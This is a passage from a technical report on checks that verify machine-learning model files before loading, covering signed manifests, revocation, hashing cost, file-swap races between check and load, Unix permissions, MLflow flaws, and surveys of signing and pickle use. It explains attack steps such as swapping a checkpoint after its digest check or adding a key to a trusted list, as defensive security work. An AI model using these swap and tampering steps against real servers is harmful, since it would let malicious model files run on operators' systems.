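Step 6 checks for environment drift, a difference between the server's software and the software used to save the model. A model saved under one version of a library may fail or behave differently under another, even if its file has not changed.

Dhekne tested 14 cases. For each, an automated job built two Python environments, saved a model in one and checked it in the other without loading it. The job failed unless Modelstamp reported exactly the expected packages. Ten cases included a change that mattered to the model, such as NumPy going from 1.26.4 to 2.0.2, and Modelstamp reported the right package each time. The other four included no such change, and it reported nothing. In one of those four, six unrelated packages changed. When Dhekne repeated that case with a small scikit-learn update added, Modelstamp reported only scikit-learn.

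Modelstamp uses a fixed table to choose which packages to compare, based on the model's class. For a scikit-learn model, for example, it compares the versions of scikit-learn, NumPy, SciPy and joblib. PyTorch is not among the nine packages it tracks, so Modelstamp would not report an upgrade from PyTorch 2.9.1 to 2.10.0.

Drift is also a poor guide to security. If someone saved a model under NumPy 1.16.0 and the server still runs 1.16.0, Modelstamp finds no drift, even though that version unpickles object arrays by default. If the operator upgrades to 1.16.3, which has a safer default, Modelstamp reports a difference. A gate that treated drift as an attack would flag the upgrade, so the gate still needs the advisory lookup in check 6.

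By default, `load()` prints a warning when it finds drift and still deserializes the file. The caller can set `on_mismatch` to `raise`, which stops the load, or to `ignore`. The default is reasonable for a data scientist working interactively, because a version change is often harmless. Dhekne's tests checked whether the reports were correct, not whether the models' predictions changed. On an unattended server, however, nobody reads the warning before the model is used. A gate should use `raise` and let an operator approve the new versions after running the model's own tests.

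### Why eight out of eight is not a detection rate

The 8/8 and 14/14 scores show that the code behaves as designed in 22 chosen cases, and Dhekne warns against reading them as detection rates. The 8/8 score could be written as 100%, because every result matched its prediction, or as 50%, because Modelstamp stopped four of the eight attacks. Neither percentage estimates how often it would stop a real attacker. Adding two more altered files to the eight attacks would raise the 50% to 60% without any change to the software.

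Estimating a detection rate requires a sample of the attacks that servers actually face, and Dhekne's eight cases were not such a sample. Even if they had been, and the gate had handled all eight correctly, that would be weak evidence. With a true failure rate *p*, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 31%.

Dhekne also wrote both the software and the tests, so a fault that Dhekne did not think of would be missing from both. Independent testers would help, and so would including files that the gate should accept, because a gate that refused everything would pass a suite made up only of damaged files. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) describes a test suite for packages of training records and model files. The suite has 16 damaged packages, four of them with a substituted checkpoint, and six intact packages that resemble damaged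 ones. The checker refused all 16 and admitted all six.

Altered files are the easiest fault to test, and several other projects have tested it. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a program that checks a model's size and SHA-256 digest before starting llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models locally. All 22 of its unit tests passed, including tests of the digest code. The automated runs on three operating systems used a 45-byte stand-in for the model, and a separate run on Windows loaded a real 491 MB model. Caleta's manifests are unsigned, so it has the same weakness as Modelstamp without a key. However, it can also record the digest of the llama.cpp program, which lets an operator pin the loader as well as the model. On a full-size checkpoint, the signed-manifest verifier in *BadEngram* (2026) passed the clean version and identified exactly the six tensors that an attack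 had changed.

### Revoked keys and old releases

Modelstamp's design leaves out revocation and release numbers, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested both in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, using a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Instead of checkpoints, they used knowledge packs, which are signed bundles of documents and a search index that an offline assistant consults. A pack's signed manifest of file hashes works much like a checkpoint's.

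They gave nine bad packs to two verifiers. The simpler one checked the hashes and accepted a signature by any trusted key. It rejected a pack with a modified passage, one with an index from a different build, and one signed with an unknown key. It accepted the other six:

- an older pack;
- the current version, issued again;
- an expired pack;
- a pack built for a different version of the assistant's search model;
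- a pack signed with a revoked key;
- a pack signed with a revoked key whose manifest named the current key.

The layered verifier also checked the version number, the expiry date, the revocation list and compatibility with the installed software. It rejected all nine and accepted a valid newer pack. Its median time was 4.55 milliseconds, compared with 4.53 for the simpler verifier, so speed is not a reason for an operator to omit checks 4 and 5.

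The first version of the layered verifier failed on the last attack in the list. It accepted a signature from any key in its store, which still included the revoked one, but checked only the key named in the manifest for revocation. An attacker with the revoked key could therefore sign a pack, name the current key in the manifest, and pass both checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw while reviewing the work, changed the verifier to use only the named key, and reran all the tests. The release 7 gate could have the same flaw if check 4 looked up a different key from the one check 2 used.

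The layered verifier rejects the version it already has. That is right when a device installs an update, but it would not suit a load gate, because check 5 has to accept the same version after a restart.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis list several conditions that they did not test. An attacker must not be able to reset the stored version number, updates to the list of trusted keys must themselves be authenticated, and a crash must not leave the records half written.

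### The cost of hashing a large checkpoint

Hashing takes far longer than the other checks on a large model, because the program has to read the whole file. Dhekne timed Modelstamp's `verify()` function, which stops before deserialization. It took 0.032 seconds for 10 MiB, 0.326 seconds for 100 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB. The rate stayed between 307 and 312 MiB per second, so the time grows in proportion to the file. For a 100 GiB checkpoint:

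> 100 × 1,024 MiB ÷ 307.1 MiB per second ≈ 333 seconds, or about five and a half minutes

This extends the measurements to a file 100 times larger than any that Dhekne tested, so the real time could be longer or shorter. Each figure is the median of three runs made after an earlier run had brought the file into memory, so the figures exclude the time to read it from disk. If a server's storage supplied only 200 MiB per second, reading 100 GiB would take about eight and a half minutes. But a program can hash several pieces of a file at once, as the OMS library can. Hashing eight pieces at a time, each at Modelstamp's rate, would take about 42 seconds if the storage could supply 2.4 GiB per second.

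For a file this large, running checks 4 and 5 before the hashing would save five and a half minutes whenever the gate refuses a withdrawn release.

#### Hashing on a graphics processor

Ordinary SHA-256 hashes a file in sequence, with the result for each block feeding into the next, so the thousands of threads on a graphics processor (GPU) cannot share the work. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses a Merkle tree instead. It cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them in parallel, and then hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains. It can first copy the whole model into one stretch of GPU memory, which doubles the memory needed, or hash the tensors where they are. For GPT2-XL, a language model that takes up 8,623 MB, hashing in place needed only 54 MB of extra memory.

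The published speeds come from very different machines and methods:

| Method | Hardware | Reported time or speed |
|---|---|---|
| *Modelstamp*, SHA-256 of the file | Processor not named, file already in memory | 1 GiB in 3.334 seconds |
| Gan and Ghodsi, ordinary hashing for comparison | 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO | GPT2-XL in up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function |
| Gan and Ghodsi, Merkle tree in place | NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU | 11 to 269 times faster than ordinary hashing |

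The two processor results are similar, at about 322 MB per second for Modelstamp and 332 MB per second for GPT2-XL. But the 26 seconds is for the slowest hash function that Gan and Ghodsi tried. Many modern processors have built-in instructions for SHA-256, which make it faster than the alternatives, so a GPU speeds it up less. The 269-times speed-up was for SHA3, a newer function. For SHA-256, the best speed-up on the RTX A6000 was about 30 times, and an NVIDIA A100 hashed GPT2-XL about 52 times as fast as the processor.

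If the 26 seconds was also for SHA3, a 269-fold speed-up would cut it to about a tenth of a second. At that rate, hashing 100 GiB would take just over a second, but a model that size would not fit in the RTX A6000's 48 GB of memory. The GPU would also have to wait for the data to arrive from disk.

Sentry's main drawback for release 7 is that it hashes tensors already in GPU memory, so PyTorch has unpickled `encoder.pt` by the time a mismatch appears. This is less dangerous with a safetensors file, which contains no code, although the parser still reads an unverified header. Sentry's digest covers only the tensors, so `labels.npy` and `config.json` would need a separate check. The publisher would also have to sign the Merkle digest, which differs from the SHA-256 digest in the existing manifest.

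Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar method for Intel GPUs. They expect it to cut the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they publish no measured times. At the 32 GB per second they give for the connection between main memory and the GPU, moving 100 GB would take at least three seconds. Their estimates for ordinary hashing are inconsistent. They put 100 GB at several minutes, which fits Modelstamp's rate, but elsewhere they allow 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

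Their paper includes a sample PyTorch loader with a flaw that a single test with an altered file would have caught. The code hashes the file and then sets `integrity_verified` to `True` without comparing the hash with an expected value. It checks signatures only if the caller supplies a list of keys, and the sample training program that uses the loader supplies none. As printed, it would load any file. Even with keys, it opens the file a second time to load it, so someone could replace the file after verification.

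### A gate with a third outcome

The gates tested so far either load a file or refuse it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, March 2026), a position paper, proposes a promotion gate that can allow, quarantine or block an artifact before it enters a trusted environment, such as a training cluster or a live service. The publisher supplies signed claims, tied to the artifact's digest, about how it trained the model and what the files contain. The gate checks the file format, verifies signatures and attestations where they exist, and scans the files for malicious code without running them. An organisation that already monitors running programs can also feed those results into the gate.

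The gate quarantines files when it has too little evidence to allow or block them. In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and uses a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and records which claims are missing, what the scan found and how to fix the problem, for instance by converting the file to a safer format. The team may then load the file in an isolated sandbox. If the file starts unexpected programs or contacts the network, the gate blocks it.

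Quarantine works when someone first brings a model into an organisation and has time to investigate. A server that restarts at night can't wait for a reviewer, so its load gate has to treat quarantine as a refusal. The server also needs its own gate because a file can change after promotion, and because the checks that Tan and colleagues list do not include a stored release number.

Tan and colleagues have not published any test results. They plan to test the gate on a malicious software package, a collection of harmful models from Hugging Face, and models with hidden backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined every file would score 100%, so coverage is useful only alongside the number of false alarms on clean files, which they also plan to report.

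### Which faults have tests

The table sets the published tests against seven faults that the release 7 gate should handle.

| Fault | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altered file | *Modelstamp*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, *Change-Provenant Supervision*, *BadEngram*; Fisa tested the digest code | Rejected in every published case |
| Replaced pair | *Modelstamp*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis | Accepted if unsigned; rejected if the server requires a key the attacker lacks |
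| Stolen key | *Modelstamp*, using a holder of the shared key | Accepted |
| Revoked signer | Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, on knowledge packs | Accepted by signature and hashes alone; rejected by the corrected layered verifier |
| Old release | *Modelstamp*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis | Accepted without a stored version number; rejected with one |
| Stale snapshot | None found | Untested |
| Wrong owner | None found | Untested |

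*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) contains the closest published work to the wrong-owner row. It compares two ways to load a file that someone replaces after verification, but the comparison doesn't cover checking who owns the file.

The closest test to a stale advisory snapshot is one in which the layered verifier rejected an expired knowledge pack. This supports the date comparison, but a load gate must also combine the snapshot's age with the result of the advisory lookup. The GitLab outage in December 2023 showed that Grype's age limit takes effect in practice, but it was unplanned and had no known right answer to check against.

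An operator could fill this gap with a few cases. Suppose the gate allows snapshots up to five days old and has already accepted snapshot 40:

| Snapshot | Advisory match for the installed loader | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 41, one day old | No | Continue |
| 41, one day old | Yes | Refuse |
| 41, six days old | Yes | Refuse |
| 41, six days old | No | Refuse, unless a grace period applies |
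| 39, four days old | No | Refuse, because the version is too low |
| Missing | Unknown | Refuse |

Each case should start from the same stored record, except for one extra step. After the gate refuses snapshot 39, the tester should offer it snapshot 41, which is one day old and has no match, and confirm that the gate accepts it. A fault like the one in `tough` shows up only at that step.

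## What replacement tests show about file ownership and permissions

Check 1 of the gate, on file ownership, guards against someone replacing a model file after it is checked but before it is loaded. The attack needs surprisingly little access because of how Unix systems such as Linux decide who may replace a file.

### Who can replace a file

Every file has an owner, which is a user account, and a group, which is a set of accounts. Its mode grants read, write and execute permission separately to the owner, the group and everyone else. Programmers write the mode as three octal digits, one for each of these three, and each digit is the sum of 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. With mode `0o640`, the owner can read and write the file, the group can only read it, and other accounts can do neither.

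A directory has the same bits, but write permission on a directory lets a program change the list of names in it. The `rename` system call moves a file to a new name. If another file already has that name, Linux replaces that file in one step, so no program ever finds the name missing. According to Linux man-pages' *rename(2)*, the caller needs write permission on the directories involved. It needs no permission on the file it replaces, so a mode of `0o444`, which lets nobody write, does not stop anyone who can write to the directory from replacing the file.

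According to OpenBSD's manual, when a directory's "sticky bit" is set, users can remove or rename a file in it only if they own the file or the directory, or are the superuser. Systems set this bit on `/tmp`, where every account can write, to stop users from deleting each other's files.

The permissions on parent folders matter too. An account that can write to `/srv` can rename `/srv/models` and put another folder in its place, however strict the permissions inside `/srv/models` are.

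### A swap in a shared model cache

Suppose the server keeps release 7 in `/srv/models/release-7`. An account called `fetch` downloads the files and owns them, and `encoder.pt` has mode `0o640`. Someone has set the folder to `0o770` so that everyone in the group `ml` can add models. The gate contains these lines:

```python
path = "/srv/models/release-7/encoder.pt"
check_digest(path, expected)                  # opens the path, reads the file
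weights = torch.load(path, weights_only=True) # opens the path again
```

An attacker has taken over `notebook`, another account in the group `ml`. The account can write to the folder that holds `encoder.pt`, but not to the file itself. The attacker prepares a false checkpoint in another folder on the same disk, because the gate would refuse a release that contained an unlisted file. After `check_digest` returns, the attacker renames the false checkpoint to `encoder.pt`. `torch.load` then opens the false file, and the gate's log shows that every check passed.

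The gap between checking a file and loading it can be long. If the gate hashes `config.json` first and `encoder.pt` last, the attacker can replace `config.json` while the gate hashes `encoder.pt`, which takes minutes for a very large checkpoint. The same fault can happen without an attacker. If an updater writes release 8 over release 7 while the gate is running, the program may load files from both. Giving each release its own folder, and never writing to that folder again, prevents this mix.

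*Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a paper about AI agents that operate web browsers, says that attackers can swap a file between its check and its use because a pathname is not a stable reference to a file. It lists shortening this gap as a common defence. A shorter gap makes the swap harder to time but still possible.

### Unsafe folders in MLflow

MLflow, an open-source platform for tracking and deploying machine-learning models, created folders that other accounts could write to. OSV's *CVE-2026-4137* (2026) covers this flaw in versions before 3.11.0. One function created temporary folders on shared network storage with mode `0o777`, which lets every account write, and another created folders for downloaded models with mode `0o770`. A local attacker could alter a model saved with cloudpickle, an extension of pickle, and run code when MLflow loaded it. The record gives the flaw a severity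 score of 7.0 out of 10 and rates the attack as difficult. It describes the flaw as most serious where machines share folders over NFS, a network file system, as they do by default on the data platform Databricks.

The flaw remained after an incomplete fix for an earlier one. GCVE's *CVE-2025-10279* (2026) describes the earlier flaw, in which MLflow built Python environments in a folder with mode `0o777`, so an attacker could overwrite the `.py` files there before MLflow ran them. Safety's *PyPI* attributes this to code that called Python's `mkdtemp`, which creates a folder that only its creator can use, and then changed the mode to `0o777`. The sticky bit on `/tmp` would not have helped, because it covers the names directly inside `/tmp` and not the contents of MLflow's folder. MLflow's developers corrected this function in version 3.4.0, but the two functions in the later record kept their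 unsafe modes until 3.11.0.

Both records describe flaws and not known break-ins. They do show that a widely used tool can create the unsafe folder without any mistake by the operator. This command lists everything in the cache that the group or other accounts can write to:

```sh
find /srv/models ! -type l -perm /022
```

### The replacement test

Li, Ma and Yan tested the swap in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (November 2026). Their service runs a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a private adapter, a set of extra weights that specialises the model for one task. The service runs inside an Intel TDX trust domain, a virtual machine whose memory the processor shields from the cloud operator.

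The experiment compared two loaders that checked the same digests. One kept the bytes it had hashed in memory and built the model from them. The other checked the files and then let the inference library open them again by path. The experiment used 12 paired blocks, 96 fresh processes and 1,080 model runs. Those totals are consistent with eight processes per block, of which six ran the model 15 times each and two stopped at the digest check.

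| When the base model's weights changed | Loader using the verified bytes | Loader reopening the path |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 180 outputs, all matching the other loader's | 180 outputs, all matching the other loader's |
| Before the check | Refused | Refused |
| After the check | All 180 outputs unchanged | All 180 outputs changed |

When the file was replaced before the check, all 24 processes rejected it and none ran the model. The digest check therefore worked in both loaders. The second loader failed only because it used a different file from the one it had checked.

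The 180 outputs are not independent trials, because the model always chose its most likely next token, so repeating a request should give the same answer. Li, Ma and Yan made the swap themselves, between the check and the load, so their result shows what happens after a well-timed swap but not how often an attacker would manage one. The weights were in Intel's OpenVINO format, and the swap changed the model's answers. With an unrestricted pickle loader, the replacement file could have run code.

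In a separate test, the files were stored on a read-only image, a packaged file system that the service could not modify. Both loaders gave the same output in all 144 pairs, and the system refused all 24 attempts by the service's account to write to the files. Reopening a file by its path is safe if nobody can change what the path leads to.

The median load took 6.17 seconds using the verified bytes, compared with 5.62 seconds for the path loader. The average ratio across 12 restarts was 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.30, so the data do not show a clear difference.

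*Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes the same attack on a system for publishing datasets, where a producer passes the check with clean data and then swaps it. The system hashes the files again just before publication, and it blocked publication in a test that altered a file after the check. Adding only this second hash to a load gate would not be enough, because the file could still be swapped before `torch.load` opens its path. In production, the dataset system also publishes versions of its files that nobody can alter.

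An operator who repeats the swap test has to make sure that the swap happens between the check and the use. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026), a paper on testing for such races, reports that in tests of other software, two automated checkers labelled 800 trials of a vulnerable program as fixed, although the attacker's change had not taken effect before the program acted. A sound test pauses the gate after the digest check, completes the swap, confirms that the new file is in place and only then lets the gate continue.

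### Loading the bytes that passed the check

The gate can close the gap by opening each file once and loading exactly the bytes it hashed:

```python
import hashlib, io, os, torch

def read_verified(folder_fd, name, owner, digest):
    fd = os.open(name, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW, dir_fd=folder_fd)
    with open(fd, "rb") as f:
        info = os.fstat(fd)
        if info.st_uid != owner or info.st_mode & 0o022:
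            raise PermissionError(f"{name}: unsafe owner or mode")
        data = f.read()
    if hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != digest:
        raise ValueError(f"{name}: digest mismatch")
    return data

data = read_verified(folder_fd, "encoder.pt", owner, digests["encoder.pt"])
weights = torch.load(io.BytesIO(data), weights_only=True)
```

`os.open` returns a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. Linux man-pages' *open(2)* explains that the descriptor still refers to that file if someone later removes the path or points it elsewhere. `os.fstat` reads the owner and mode through the descriptor, so they belong to the file that the gate is about to read. The mask `0o022` selects the write bits for the group and for everyone else.

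`O_NOFOLLOW` makes the call fail if `encoder.pt` is a symbolic link, but Linux still follows links in the earlier parts of a path. The gate should therefore open the release folder first, check its owner and mode in the same way, and pass the folder's descriptor as `folder_fd`. It should also reject file names that contain a slash.

A descriptor protects against renaming, but not against an account that writes into the same file. The mode check does not fully prevent such writes, because Linux checks permissions when a program opens a file, and a program that already has it open for writing can continue after someone tightens the mode. Reading the whole file into memory removes this problem, because a change made before or during the read causes a digest mismatch and a later change does not affect `data`.

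With this procedure, the digest alone protects `encoder.pt`, but the owner and mode check is still worth keeping as a backup. It takes almost no time, can reject the file before a long hash begins, and alerts the operator to a folder that other programs may be reading by path.

While `torch.load` builds the tensors, `data` holds a second copy of the whole file, so a 10 GiB checkpoint needs about 20 GiB of memory at the peak. Li, Ma and Yan recorded peaks of up to 3.47 GiB for their model process, but did not separate out how much came from the verified bytes. If memory is short, the gate can copy the file into a folder that only its own account can write to, then hash and load that copy, which uses disk space instead.

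### Memory-mapped files

Memory mapping avoids the second copy, but it reopens the check-to-load gap if another account can write to the file. The Linux man page *mmap(2)* does not specify whether later changes to a file appear in a private mapping, which keeps the program's own changes out of the file. The program may therefore use different bytes from the ones that were hashed.

With `torch.load`, changing the file after loading begins is more likely to alter the weights than to run code, because PyTorch reads the pickle program first and leaves only the weights on disk. An attacker can also shorten the file, which crashes the process when it reads the missing part. Renaming another file over the path does not affect an existing mapping.

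Mapping is safe if nobody can change the file's contents. One practical way to ensure that is a read-only image like the one in the TDX study, which held the program, its libraries and the model in about 649 MiB. Every new release needs a new image, and someone who controls the host could swap the whole image. Li, Ma and Yan guarded against a swap by having each party check the image's measurements, which the system records at startup, before sending any secrets. A container with a read-only view of an ordinary host folder has weaker protection, because accounts on the host may still be able to write to that folder.

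fs-verity is a Linux feature that makes single files permanently read-only. The kernel builds a Merkle tree over the file and checks every block against it when reading from disk, including reads through a memory mapping. If a block does not match, the read fails. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, a program can fetch the file's fs-verity digest in constant time. With the usual settings, the tree adds about 1/127 to the file's size, or roughly 806 MiB for a 100 GiB checkpoint.

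The fs-verity digest differs from the SHA-256 digest in the publisher's manifest, so the gate has to link the two once. It should first turn on fs-verity, which fails if any program still has the file open for writing, then compute the ordinary SHA-256 digest and compare it with the manifest. If they match, the gate stores the fs-verity digest for later loads. Hashing first would leave a gap in which the file could change.

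The fs-verity feature protects a file's contents but not its name. Anyone who can write to the folder can still rename, delete or replace the file. The kernel can require a signature on fs-verity files, but an attacker could still put the signed `encoder.pt` from release 5 where release 7's should be. The gate therefore has to open the file, compare its fs-verity digest with the expected one and load the file through the same descriptor.

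| Method | Change to the file's contents | Another file moved to the same path | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then reopen the path | Not stopped | Not stopped | None |
| Load the verified bytes | Harmless | Harmless | A second copy in memory |
| Read-only image | Blocked | Blocked | A new image for each release |
| fs-verity | Blocked | Harmless only if the gate loads through the descriptor it checked | An additional digest and a supported file system |

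fs-verity supports only ext4, f2fs and btrfs, according to Debian's copy of the kernel 6.17.8 documentation (*fsverity.rst*). It doesn't support NFS, so it can't be used on the shared storage where MLflow's flaw was most serious.

### The gate's own files

An attacker who cannot alter release 7 might alter the files that the gate relies on to judge it.

| File | What someone with write access could do |
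|---|---|
| Trusted keys | Add their own key, so that check 2 accepts their releases |
| Revocation list | Delete it, or restore an older signed copy |
| Advisory snapshot | Restore an older copy that is still within the age limit |
| Stored release number | Lower it from 7 to 4, so that release 5 passes, or raise it so high that nothing passes |

Signatures protect the contents of the revocation list and the advisory snapshot, and version numbers stop the gate from accepting older copies, provided that nobody can change the stored numbers. The gate has nothing to check the trusted keys or the stored numbers against, so, unlike `encoder.pt`, they depend mainly on their owner and mode for protection. The gate should open these files as it opens the release, and refuse to run if another account can write to them or to any folder above them.

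The account that runs the model should not be able to write to any of these files, because it is the account an attacker is most likely to control. It opens checkpoints and answers requests from outside, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in PyTorch or the web server gets that account's permissions. Suppose an attacker gets in through PyTorch 2.9.1 and adds a key to the trusted list. The operator upgrades PyTorch and restarts the server, but the gate now accepts any release the attacker signs. If the account had been unable to write to the list, the upgrade and a clean restart would have ended the attacker's access, unless the attacker had changed something else that the account could write to.

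The operator can divide the work among several accounts. The superuser owns the trusted keys, which the gate only reads. An updating account writes new revocation lists and snapshots, and the gate's account writes the stored numbers. The model's account can read the release but cannot write to any of these files. The model must not run as the superuser, because ordinary permission bits would not restrict it.

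Under this division, the gate cannot run as a function inside the model server, where it would have the model's account. It needs its own process, which must pass on what it verified without sending a path. On Linux, the gate can copy the verified bytes into an in-memory file, seal the file against further writing and pass its descriptor to the model server. The server can then map the file safely because nobody can change it.

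### Checks that cannot be completed

Most permission failures have nothing to do with an attacker. Suppose the account `fetch` owns the manifest, which has mode `0o600`, and a container runs the gate under user number 10001. The gate cannot open the manifest. A gate that catches this error, logs a warning and carries on will load the release without having checked any digest. The next fault is harder to notice:

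```python
if os.path.exists("/gate/state/revocations.json"):
    check_revocations()
```

`os.path.exists` also returns `False` when the account has no permission to look inside the folder. The gate then silently skips check 4, even though the revocation list is present and correct.

The gate must fail closed in both cases, because an attacker who can change a file's mode can cause the same error on purpose. The error message should distinguish a file the gate could not read from one whose digest did not match, because staff repair them differently. They can fix the unreadable manifest by adding the gate's account to the file's group and setting the mode to `0o640`. Setting everything to `0o777` would also clear the error, but it would repeat MLflow's mistake.

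Some containers translate user numbers, so a file that belongs to user 1001 on the host may appear to belong to a different user inside the container. The operator has to set the owner check to expect the number the gate sees there. Linux normally shows 65534 for any owner it cannot translate. The operator should not accept that number as the expected owner, because it could stand for many accounts.

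These cases test the permission rules on a copy of release 7, using a gate that loads verified bytes:

| Change to the copy | Correct result |
|---|---|
| None | Load |
| Manifest set to mode `0o000` | Refuse, reporting an unreadable file |
| Release folder set to mode `0o770` | Refuse |
| `encoder.pt` given to another account | Refuse |
| `encoder.pt` replaced by a link to an identical file | Refuse |
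| `encoder.pt` swapped after the digest check | Load the original weights |

The tester should run the replacement tests under the account that the gate uses in production. The superuser can normally read a file with mode `0o000`, so under that account a checkpoint meant to be unreadable would load without an error, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the gate is faulty.

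## What surveys of published models found

Release 7 came with a signed manifest, so checks 2 and 3 have something to verify. Few models on public sites seem to have one. Researchers have counted signatures, file formats and missing records on those sites, and their counts show how often a gate would have the evidence it needs. The counts exclude models that companies train for their own use or send directly to customers.

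### Which hubs sign models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, using the OMS format. According to NVIDIA's post *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a signed model's page has a "Signed" badge, and the command-line tool lists whether each model has a signed version. The signature is always NVIDIA's own, even on models developed elsewhere, such as the post's example of a Llama 3.1 model from Meta. Verifying that signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not whether they match the ones Meta released.

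OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (July 2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, confirms the uploader's identity and signs on their behalf. This is much like the hub-based signing that Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed. The post lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but it calls the work an experiment and gives no date for a general launch, so operators can't assume that a model from Kaggle is signed.

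Hugging Face marks commits that publishers have signed with a PGP key. A signed commit shows who made a change to a repository, but it does not give the gate a manifest to compare with a folder of files on a server. Publishers can add OMS signatures to their releases themselves. IBM does so for its Granite models, but labels the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes.

There appears to be no published count of models with OMS signatures on any hub. The nearest substitutes are two counts of signed commits on Hugging Face, and both predate OMS:

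- *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. Only two of the organisations that Hugging Face had verified owned such a repository.
- *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covered about 100,000 repositories with at least five commits each. Of the 2.02 million commits made in 2023, about 1,240 had signatures, and Hugging Face marked 296 of those as valid. That is one commit in roughly 6,800.

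The researchers could not find out why the other signatures failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys. The counts may overstate how many models were protected, since a signed correction to a `README.md` file counts as much as a signed upload of weights. Neither count includes models that companies sign inside their own networks.

Adoption depends heavily on whether a site requires signing. Maven Central, the main public site for Java packages, requires it, and *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* found signatures on 97.1% of the files published there in 2023. Only 72.9% of those signatures passed verification, so a gate that refused every failure would have rejected more than a quarter of the signed files. Almost all the failures came from problems with public keys.

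More than half of those failures involved keys that had expired by the time of the study. Most of these keys were still valid when the publisher signed, so a check before loading that had a trustworthy record of signing times could have accepted many of the files. Model hubs that make signing compulsory will also need to record signing times and publish keys.

### Whether users check

A signature protects a server only if something verifies it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found that verification was still manual on the serving side.

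Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied the code that developers write around models. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026 for problems such as unsafe pickle content or hidden backdoors. Public GitHub projects referenced 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 21,000 places.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how developers load these models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. They turned each file into a graph of how data moves through the program and searched the graphs for recurring structures. None of the recurring structures contained a check on where the model came from. Developers often switched off safety settings or relied on the framework's defaults.

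This method cannot detect rare checks because it searches only for common structures. It would also miss a check that runs in a separate deployment script before the program starts. The sample may lean towards careless users, since developers who verify models are more likely to avoid flagged ones. The result is good evidence that checks are uncommon in public code that uses risky models, but it does not show what companies do on private servers.

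One model flagged in the study, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appears in 449 repositories, and other people have trained 24 models from it. A revocation entry for the original's digest would not match any of those 24, because each has its own weights and so its own digest. Nguyen and colleagues traced 419 such descendants of the flagged models using labels that publishers add themselves, so the true number may be higher. A publisher that withdraws a model because someone tampered with its training data should therefore warn people who have built on it and list the digests of any descendants it knows about.

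### How many models still use pickle

Pickle's share determines how often a gate has to rely on step 7, the restricted loading modes. The 44.9% figure from Kellas and colleagues dates from March 2025. *DITTO*, published in October 2026, gives a much lower figure, but for a different group of repositories.

| | Kellas and colleagues | *DITTO* |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 16,661, with at least 1,000 downloads a month | 10,023, with more than 1,000 downloads a month |
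| Date of creation | Any time up to March 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| How the researchers identified pickle | File extensions | Hugging Face's scan results, plus tests of files without one |
| Repositories containing pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% |

The second sample leaves out older repositories, where publishers have often kept the old pickle file after converting a model to safetensors, so the two figures do not show a fall from 44.9% to 9.3%. Kellas and colleagues also found that monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle were rising.

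The methods differ too. *DITTO* found that 580 of the 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle did not need it, so counting by extension would have given a total about 6% too high in its sample. That error is far too small to explain the gap between the two percentages.

The newer survey shows that publishers still release new models in pickle. It found 9,544 pickle files in 929 repositories, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

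Step 7 would reject some of these files even if nobody had tampered with them. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and compared the functions their files call with the allowlist that PyTorch uses when `weights_only=True`. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one file needed a function outside the list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

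Private use of pickle could be higher than either figure, because a team that saves its own models with `torch.save` has pickle files regardless of which formats models on Hugging Face use.

### How a converted copy loses its signature

Many people who run language models on their own computers load a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, instead of the original publisher's files. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, and roughly a third of that in a common 4-bit type. The usual format for these copies is GGUF, which llama.cpp reads. Like safetensors, GGUF holds data rather than executable code, so the main question is whether the weights are genuine.

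If a volunteer converts `encoder.pt` from release 7 into a 4-bit GGUF file and uploads it, check 3 rejects the new file. The conversion changes almost every byte, so the file's digest is not in the publisher's manifest. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who made it, not whether they altered the weights during conversion.

An outsider can link the two files by repeating the conversion from the signed weights and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether publishers give enough information for that. They took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two held no model weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For one file in each repository, they looked for:

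- the original weights;
- the calibration data, if the publisher used any, which show the converter which weights matter most;
- the version of the conversion software;
- some record of the environment, such as the compiler, its settings or the type of processor.

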